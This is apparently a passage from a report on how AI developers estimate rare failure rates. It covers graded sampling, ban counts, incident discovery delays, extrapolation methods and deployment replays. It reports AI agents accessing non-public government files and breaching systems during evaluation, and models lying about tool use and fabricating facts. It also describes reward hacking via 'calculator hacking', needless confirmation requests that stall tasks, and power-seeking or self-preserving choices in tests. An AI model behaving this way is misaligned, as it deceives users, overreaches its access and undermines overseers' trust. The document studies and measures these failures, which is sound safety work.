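A grader reading the keyword conversations one at a time would have correctly labelled them harmless. The abuse was in the coordination between accounts, so no rate per turn or per conversation could have captured it.

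Anthropic has also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after a launch. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. The company had tested the feature beforehand but recognised that it could not anticipate every risk. Once a run like this reveals a new kind of failure, the developer can write a grader for it and measure its rate.

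Anthropic's more recent research on rare harms, such as the 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, relies on graders too.

### The graded random sample

To estimate the rate of a rare failure from a sample, a developer chooses an exposure unit, such as the assistant turn, and a period. It samples units from that period uniformly at random and applies one fixed grader for each category of failure. The estimated rate is the number of units flagged divided by the number graded, and an interval around it shows the uncertainty from random sampling. OpenAI's production rates for GPT-5.4 are estimates of this kind.

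How the developer draws the sample can change the result. Tamkin and colleagues used two methods for Clio. One selects conversations directly, so long and short ones are equally likely to be chosen. The other selects individual model replies and keeps the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies.

For example, half of the invented chatbot's conversations might have two assistant turns and the other half eight, with all 200 of the bad conversations in the longer half. Selecting conversations directly would give the correct rate of 20 per million, apart from chance. If the developer selected replies instead, 80% of the sample would be long conversations, of which 40 per million are bad. A grader that read each one in full would give a rate of

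0.8 × 40 = 32 per million conversations,

which is 60% too high. The developer could correct this by giving each conversation a weight of one divided by its number of turns. (Clio also cuts the transcript off at the selected reply, so a grader would miss any failure that came later.) For a rate per turn, selecting replies is the right method, provided that the grader labels only the selected reply.

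The grader also has to rate the right thing. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 500,000 random conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. On 200 conversations, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That agreement is good enough for comparing clusters, which was the purpose of the scores.

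These scores would be a poor basis for a tail rate because they mix the user's situation with the model's response. The scale gives "potential self-harm" as an example of a 4, so a conversation in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts could get a high score even if the model responded well. A rank correlation also doesn't show how many conversations fall on the wrong side of a given threshold. For the invented chatbot, a better grader would check only whether the reply wrongly claims that two medicines are safe to take together.

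Keeping the same grader over time can conflict with other aims. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models to improve its privacy protections. A developer that replaces a grader should run both the old and new graders on the same sample to see how much of any later change in results comes from the grader.

If failures are rare and independent, the number in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. When the sample contains k failures, a rough 95% interval for the expected count is

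k ± 1.96 × √k.

This approximation is poor for small counts, so the table uses exact intervals. Each row assumes a sample of 700,000 turns, about the size of OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4.

| Failures found | Estimated rate per million turns | 95% interval per million turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.04 to 8.0 |
| 7 | 10 | 4.0 to 21 |
| 26 | 37 | 24 to 54 |
| 100 | 143 | 116 to 174 |

The third row matches the rate at which GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm. Even in that row, the top of the interval is more than twice the bottom. With a single failure, the rate is very uncertain, since the top of the interval is about 200 times the bottom. All these intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the grader makes no mistakes.

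The rough formula also shows how large a sample the developer needs. Estimating a rate to within 20% either way requires 1.96/√k = 0.2, so the sample must contain about 96 failures (k ≈ 96). At 37 failures per million turns, finding 96 takes about 2.6 million turns. At one per million, it takes 96 million turns, nearly two weeks of the invented chatbot's entire traffic.

A screener can reduce this work when the developer knows in what situation the failure occurs. In the invented chatbot's traffic, a cheap model could first pick out the 10,000 weekly conversations about combining medicines, and an expensive grader could then read all of them. If neither model made mistakes, the developer would find all 200 bad conversations while using the expensive grader on only one conversation in a thousand. With a random 1% sample, the grader would read ten times as many conversations and find about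 two bad ones. However, failures in conversations that the screener misses are not counted, and the method doesn't help with failures that could occur in any kind of conversation.

### Abuse monitoring and ban counts

Abuse monitoring aims to stop people from misusing the model, so developers look hardest where they expect abuse rather than examining all traffic evenly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining automatic detection with user reports and acting against accounts that break the rules.

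Anthropic publishes a count of banned accounts every six months. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

Bans therefore rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and it doesn't publish the number of accounts or conversations alongside the bans, so there is no denominator. Leaving aside wrongful bans,

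bans = accounts × share that break the rules × share of those that the developer catches.

If the number of accounts had doubled and Anthropic had caught four times the share of offenders, bans would have risen eightfold without any change in how often users break the rules. Automated accounts also distort the ban count, because one person can open thousands of them and may open more after each ban.

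The grounds for a ban may also have changed. Until August 2025, Anthropic described the figure in terms of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. Since January 2026, it has also included its terms of service and supported regions policy in the description. If the count follows the description, the recent totals include people banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country.

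Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material show how a count depends on the detection tools used. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material. Most came from hash matching, which recognises copies of known images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises new images. Without the classifier, the total could have been about 13% lower for the same amount of abuse.

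Appeals don't show how many bans were mistaken. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals, compared with about 4% in late 2024. But appeals amounted to only 3.5% of the bans in 2026, and a wrongly banned user has more reason to appeal than someone who runs a network of fake accounts. The share of all bans that were mistaken could therefore be far below 11%.

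Even with a denominator, a ban rate would describe users' behavior more than the model's. Anthropic can ban someone for requests that Claude refused, even though the model behaved well. A model that reinforces a user's delusions may be failing badly, but no ban would result if the user broke no rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues cite an early OpenAI report on covert influence operations, from May 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic described state-aligned groups and commercial spyware vendors that had used Claude to build surveillance systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* recounts several of Anthropic's cases, including a single subscriber who used Claude to do the engineering work for a whole surveillance platform.

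In another case, Anthropic traced attacks on roughly fifty organisations to two people whom it described as undergraduates in China. This could be counted as one operation, two users or fifty targets. The company also chooses which investigations to publish, and can investigate more cases by hiring more investigators. Threat reports are good evidence of what people can do with a model and how serious the consequences can be, but the number of cases in them is weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

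### Delay between an incident and its count

A count can also be too low because some incidents are still undiscovered. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI learned of this only in August and notified the government in September.

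The incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so the agent was not working for a customer. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a longer extract from the statement, in which OpenAI adds that the model was experimental, was not intended for release, and lacked some of the safeguards in public products. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether this was a training run or a test, though Pearlman describes it as an evaluation.

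The incident therefore doesn't belong in a tail rate for production traffic, and even perfect monitoring of ChatGPT's users would have missed it. But the task was an ordinary one. The model was supposed to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises the more exact timeline given in documents later tabled in the Australian parliament. The incident took place early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. The date of the public announcement comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

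| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency read the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announced the incident | 97 |

For the first 54 days, no count, even one made inside OpenAI, would have included this incident. A count based on public reports, like the database searches by Mengesha and colleagues, would have omitted it for more than three months. The portal's owner hadn't noticed the breach either, and Cyprus Mail reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

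OpenAI found the incident in a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The review covered what the parliamentary documents describe as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and identified activity involving four Australian public bodies. Dividing four by the number of runs would not give a usable failure rate, because OpenAI hasn't published how many incidents such a review would miss.

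The four cases also differed in severity. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed. Whether this counts as a breach or an attempted breach depends on how "breach" is defined.

OpenAI's account of the Medicare case also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A developer may therefore have to revise an incident's severity after counting it.

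Pearlman reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' testing as far back as November 2025, so the number of known incidents from those months could still rise. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet. If they ignored these accidents, the most recent months would always look safer than they were.

To see the effect on a trend, take a developer whose agents cause 20 incidents every month. It discovers 40% of them in the same month, 70% by the end of the next month and 90% by the end of the month after that. At the end of September, its records would show:

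| Month | Actual incidents | Discovered by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| July | 20 | 18 |
| August | 20 | 14 |
| September | 20 | 8 |

Incidents appear to have fallen by more than half in two months, although nothing has changed. If the developer knows how long incidents usually take to discover, it can divide each count by the share of incidents it expects to have discovered so far. For September, this gives 8 / 0.4 = 20, the correct number. The correction fails if the delays change, for example because the developer starts a large review that uncovers many old incidents at once. It also can't account for incidents that nobody will ever discover, unless the developer can estimate their number some other way.

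A graded random sample has much less of this problem for failures the developer already knows about, because the developer can run the grader on each reply soon after the model produces it. For a new kind of failure, the developer has to write the grader first, and can then apply it only to past periods whose logs it has kept.

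## Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Since 2025, several research groups have published methods that extrapolate the rate of a rare failure from a small sample, at least for some failures. The argument for live measurement assumes that nobody can do this. If the methods work on real misbehaviour, a developer could estimate the rate before release instead of relying only on live traffic.

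### Elicitation probability

An ordinary test records one answer per prompt and labels it as harmful or not. Two prompts can both pass even if one produces a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer on a single attempt, so it distinguishes the two. The tail rate per prompt is the average of p over the prompts that people actually send.

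The same tail rate can therefore come from different patterns of failure. The invented chatbot gives a bad answer in 2% of its conversations about combining medicines. If every such question has a 2% chance of a bad answer, a developer could take ten of the questions, sample thousands of answers to each, and get close to the true 2%. But if 2% of the questions always get a bad answer and the others never do, ten randomly chosen questions would have an 82% chance of including none of the bad ones, in which case resampling them would never reveal the failure.

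Real models seem to be somewhere in between. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most predictable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one. (Some of these may be the grader's mistakes, since one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough.)

Measuring a small elicitation probability by resampling takes a lot of compute, because a prompt that fails once in a million attempts needs millions of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one specific harmful sentence for each dangerous substance and using the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write exactly that sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model. But the same information can be worded in many ways, so the result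 understates the overall chance of a harmful answer.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict how dangerous the worst of n prompts would be after testing a much smaller number, m. They first turn each prompt's elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. The method then relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For many kinds of random quantity, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially. If the scores behave this way and S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

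log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape by analogy with the regular way in which language models' errors fall as training grows. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove much, so the case for the method rests on how well its forecasts do.

To make a forecast, they take the ten highest scores among the m prompts and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S at those scores. They then extend the line. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

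−log n = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Reversing the score gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The paper's final formula has log n − b, but the line before it implies log n + b. This looks like a typo, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who copied the formula.

A developer finds that the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has one of 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52. For the top 1-in-100,000 prompt, log n is 11.51, so

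Q = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) ≈ −1.41, and p = exp(−exp(1.41)) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

A quicker way to get the same forecast is to note that, on the fitted line, each tenfold increase in n divides log p by the same factor, here 1.5. In base 10, log p therefore goes from −6 to −4, −2.67 and −1.78, and the last value is a probability of about 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 99.6%. The misprinted formula would also give 98.6% for the 1-in-100 prompt, whose measured probability was one in a million.

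Averaging p over the whole fitted curve gives a tail rate of about 1.3 per million prompts. This forecast is far more precise than the rule of three, by which 1,000 clean answers would only show that the rate is below 3,000 per million. But over 90% of the estimate comes from prompts rarer than one in a thousand, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about one of these, so nearly all of the estimate depends on the line staying straight beyond the data.

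### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking information about 19 chemical and biological dangers. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the real values. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts as well as the worst ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

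| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

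Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

Two further tests were closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the chance of a fixed sentence. They looked at cases where no prompt in the small set had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this correctly 75% of the time. In the other test, they used ordinary instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and checked whether any of them would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.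 The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does as an agent.

These results from February 2025 were promising, but they don't show that the method works at the scale of a large chatbot. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the larger sets could themselves have served as evaluation sets. In a related experiment on searching for harmful prompts, they found that the forecasts were too high and that the error grew as they extrapolated further.

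Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that this estimator inherently tends to predict too many failures in the typical case. For safety, overpredicting is better than underpredicting. But this tendency is offset when the deployment prompts include a rare type on which the model often fails and the evaluation set happens to contain none of that type.

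In the worked example, the model might always fail on an unusual kind of prompt that makes up one in every 10,000. Those prompts would add 100 failures per million. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them. In that case, the fitted line would still predict 1.3 failures per million, almost 80 times too low, and the developer could not detect the error from the sample.

### Importance sampling

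Later work has focused on how much sampling it takes to measure a small probability for a given prompt. Direct sampling needs about 100/p answers to estimate a probability p with a standard error of 10% of p. For a model that is 99.999% reliable ("five nines"), that means ten million answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampling needed at such low failure rates as prohibitive.

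Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a proposal, an altered version of the model that fails more often. The researcher then corrects for the alteration. If the original model would write an answer y with probability p(y) and the proposal with probability q(y), each failure counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1:

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over the failures among N answers.

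For example, a model might produce one particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, while the proposal produces it once in ten. Among 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 100 would be failures. Each would have a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the weights would total about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in 100,000, the correct rate. Sampling 1,000 answers directly from the model would probably have found no failures.

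The method can give very inaccurate estimates if failures take more than one form. For example, the original model might also produce a second harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, while the proposal produces it only once in a million. The true failure rate is then two in 100,000. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the second answer never appears and the estimate is only half the true rate. When it does appear, it counts as 10 failures and makes the estimate about 500 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but a developer who runs the method once will almost certainly get a wrong estimate, with no sign that it is wrong.

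Researchers can also change which inputs they sample instead of changing the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* oversamples inputs that are likely to trigger a behaviour, then reweights them to correct for the oversampling. This requires knowing how probable each input is in real use, which is hard to determine for human conversations.

### How researchers make failures more common

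Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering a model's internal activations. They record the activations on harmful and harmless requests and take the difference between the two averages to get a direction associated with refusing. Weakening the activations along this direction makes the model refuse less. Too much steering would make the answers unlike those of the original model, so they blend the steered and original models' predictions and can switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. They use a similar procedure with other directions to estimate how often a model flatters users or makes up facts.

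Steering needs examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to find if the behaviour is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The method trains the proposal towards something related to the failure but easier to measure. If the failure were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the training could make delete commands more likely. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model, and the method strengthens the penalty when a few answers start to dominate the estimate. But the check for dominant answers uses only answers the proposal produced, so it can find no problem even when the proposal misses an entire type of failure.

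In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) study failures that a developer has already tried to remove with further training. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after that training and reverse the change, continuing past the original model until failures are common. The position along this path is α, which is −1 for the retrained model and 0 for the original.

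In their main example, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails if the running time could leak information about them. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. The researchers then work out how quickly the probability of each failed answer changes with α. The average of these values is s, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the logarithm follows a straight line, the failure rate at any other position β is

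P(β) = P(α) × exp((β − α) × s).

With an illustrative slope of 1.6, moving from 4.5 to −1 gives 0.12 × exp(−8.8), or about 18 failures per million. A 10% error in the slope s would change this estimate by a factor of about 2.4. The method builds on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, in which Pernice and Aranguri measured failure rates at several points along a similar path and fitted the line to those.

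*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* takes another approach, multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. If a sample has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of nine successive thresholds, the chance of passing them all is one in a billion. At each threshold, the algorithm discards the samples that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. The method of Liu, Didier and colleagues uses the same general idea.

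The July 2026 paper applies splitting to a model's internal activations. It draws samples from an approximation of how activations vary across a specified set of inputs, so its estimate is only as accurate as that approximation. Searching the inputs themselves often found none that triggered the rarest events, and so wrongly estimated their probability as zero.

### What the estimates have been checked against

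The four papers from 2026 tested their methods on very different events.

| Work | Event | Lowest rate checked | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | A chosen token is the model's top prediction | About 1 in a billion | Compares methods by accuracy on a limited computing budget |
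| Yang and colleagues | A chosen token appears in the output | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computation on average, for rates below 1 in 10 million |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 graded answers, plus ungraded ones, where direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands |

The one-in-a-billion results concern single tokens rather than misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could check the true rates. At each step of an ordinary output, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the one being studied. Adding up that token's probabilities until it first appears, then averaging the totals over many outputs, gives its true rate even if it never appears. No such shortcut exists for a reply that reinforces a delusion, so checking a rate of one in a billion to within 10% would take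 about 100 billion samples.

Even among these convenient events, about one in twenty estimates for the rarest ones was off by more than a factor of 16. Each estimate used 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

For behaviour that would worry a developer, forecasts have been checked only down to rates of a few failures per 100,000 answers. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in production at close to that rate, 3.7 per 100,000 turns. The evidence for forecasts of lower rates is much weaker. Angell and colleagues estimate a rate of five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, but their comparison samples contained only 10,000 answers each. In a sample of that size, a single failure gives a measured rate of one in 10,000.

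The study of insecure code shows most clearly how these methods fail. Of the 41 estimates that Reichherzer and colleagues made by extending a line, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. Importance sampling on the same answers worked well for short expressions, which can fail in only one way. On longer functions, one estimate was 1.3% of the direct count and another was 11 times too high, because the altered model rarely wrote the programs that caused the real failures. Extending the line avoided the largest errors, but one estimate was still about eight times too low and another five times too high. The researchers could explain the errors only by looking at the direct counts, which a developer using the method would not have.

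All of these experiments used small or medium-sized models and short tasks. The methods also require access to a model's weights or token probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside auditors often don't. Angell and colleagues note that extending their method to multi-turn conversations would require a simulated user, which would introduce its own errors.

### Where the prompts come from

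Defenders of live measurement also object that these methods either take the prompts as given or assume they match those in deployment, when only usage data shows what people ask. A developer could know the exact failure probability of every prompt in a test set and still not know how often the model will fail in deployment.

The objection fits the evidence so far. Jones and colleagues had a model write their prompts, then drew both the small and the large sets from the same pool. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The prediction was good, but the split was random, so both parts followed the same distribution. Prompts sent after a product launch may follow a different distribution from the test prompts. None of these papers compared a forecast with a rate measured in production. Angell and colleagues call estimating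 rates on prompts typical of ordinary use an "extremely valuable extension".

But the objection shows only that a developer needs real prompts, and these don't have to come from the new model's own users. They could come from a small beta test or from past conversations, which the developer can replay with the new model. The developer can also use far less data than a direct count requires.

In the invented chatbot's traffic, a developer who waits for dangerous replies about medicines to happen needs about 500,000 conversations to find ten. If every question about combining medicines has the same 2% chance of a dangerous answer, the developer can instead collect ten such questions from about 10,000 past conversations and sample many answers to each. Both methods estimate the rate of dangerous replies with a relative standard error of roughly 30%. But if 2% of the questions always fail and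 the others never do, the developer still needs about 500,000 conversations to find ten that fail.

Failures that depend on an unusual situation are the hardest for a small beta test to catch. A test with 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 100,000. If the model always failed in that situation, it would cause ten failures per million conversations. If the test missed the situation, neither importance sampling nor more answers to the collected prompts would reveal these failures. A line fitted to the collected prompts might account for the missing ones if they followed the same pattern, but nobody could confirm from the sample that they do.

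Past usage is also a poor guide when people's behaviour changes. Jones and colleagues point out that users may take a more capable model into new settings, and that attackers may adapt their prompts to each model. Old logs can't contain attacks invented after the release. For a first product, the developer has only beta-test data, and the volunteers may be more experienced or careful than later users.

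Forecasting can continue after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far in live traffic and using it to predict how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. The developer could then see the risk rising before the first failure reached a user.

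## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer with a model in service has millions of real prompts. It can take the openings of past conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply to each, and count the failures. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Unlike the extrapolation methods, it starts from what people typed, and OpenAI has compared the method's forecasts with failure rates measured after release.

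OpenAI researchers published an earlier version, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. Williams and colleagues used its categories of misaligned behaviour with small changes. Their study appeared in June 2026 and was revised in July. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a shorter account for general readers.

### How a replay works

The developer first picks user messages at random from recent traffic. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and discards everything after it. Longer conversations supply more prefixes, which is appropriate when measuring a rate per turn.

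The new model then writes only the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any important ones, then writes and freezes a grader's instructions for each kind. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that its grader flags.

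After the release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic to check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were. Adjusting the graders at this stage could make poor forecasts look good.

A replay keeps the user situations fixed and changes only the model's response. In the invented chatbot's traffic, 12 of every million turns contain a dangerous reply about medicines. If a new model made this mistake half as often, a replay of 10 million turns would contain about 60 dangerous replies instead of 120, and the forecast would be 6 per million. But if twice as many people asked about medicines after the release, the live rate would be 12 per million, twice the forecast, even though the replay had measured the model correctly.

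The prefixes also contain the old model's replies. A new model that challenged a delusion in its first reply might never face the tenth message of a conversation in which the old model had played along.

### The test on GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers used each model's conversations to forecast the next model's behaviour. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

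They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

In those nine categories, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of them, and the replays did so in 12. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the replays predicted a fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 turns but the live rate rose from 53 to 89.

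This gap comes partly from extremism, which accounts for three of the 12 successes by replays and three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. The replay rates for extremism were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 turns. With about 200,000 conversations per model, that suggests between one and three flagged replies, so a single reply could have turned any of the three extremism forecasts into a tie. Without extremism, replays score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts scores seven out of ten.

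When the live rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in eight of 14 cases, compared with nine for Challenging Prompts. Small changes matter less for a release decision, but a small predicted rise or fall is weak evidence that the live rate will move in that direction.

Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a straight line. A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates differ so much between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 turns and produced extremist content in fewer than five, so any method that ranks fabrication as common and extremism as rare will do well.

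The published rates for GPT-5.4 show that the correlation proves little. On the same scale, the live rates correlate at about 0.88 with the replay forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is also about the same for both, a factor of 1.5.

### Against the assumption that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues had preregistered a formal test of whether replays beat the old rates. If a forecast gives a failure the probability p, and K failures then occur in N live turns, the forecast's score is

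−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score means the forecast made the live result less surprising. For GPT-5.4, the replays scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replays about two times in three.

The table shows six of the categories, in failures per 100,000 turns. "Confirmation hacking" means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

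| Category | GPT-5.2 live rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, an increase that assuming no change would have missed. But they also forecast that the new model would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot slightly less often than GPT-5.2, when the real rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

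Common failures affect the score most, so the result depended heavily on a few categories. The replays would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been excluded, while excluding lying about tools would have given the old rates a much larger lead. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that replays forecast rates better overall, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

Williams and colleagues point out that replays did better in the categories that matter, the 11 whose live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay estimates were closer to the new live rates than the old rates were in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine.

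This comparison is less informative than it appears. When the old rate is used as a prediction, its error equals the change in the rate, so choosing the categories that changed most means choosing those where the old rates were least accurate. A developer also can't tell before release which categories these will be. Still, developers most need to know about increases in serious failures, and replays can provide a warning of them.

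### Revised forecasts

The GPT-5.4 test went through three versions. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April.

When they checked, they found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the estimates based on Challenging Prompts, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made replays look better by comparison. The table gives the p-values for each version.

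| Version | Replays against no change | Replays against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and replays scored better in six of the nine categories. But Williams and colleagues, who published all three versions, say that nobody should treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the results. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and those did not significantly beat either alternative.

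### Calculator hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the model's developers wanted. GPT-5.1 showed a new form that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web.

GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when Williams and colleagues had it replay GPT-5's conversations, and they report that the automated audit would have caught the problem before release. Unlike reading old logs, a replay can reveal a failure that the old model never showed. However, they made this check in retrospect, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would find a rare failure.

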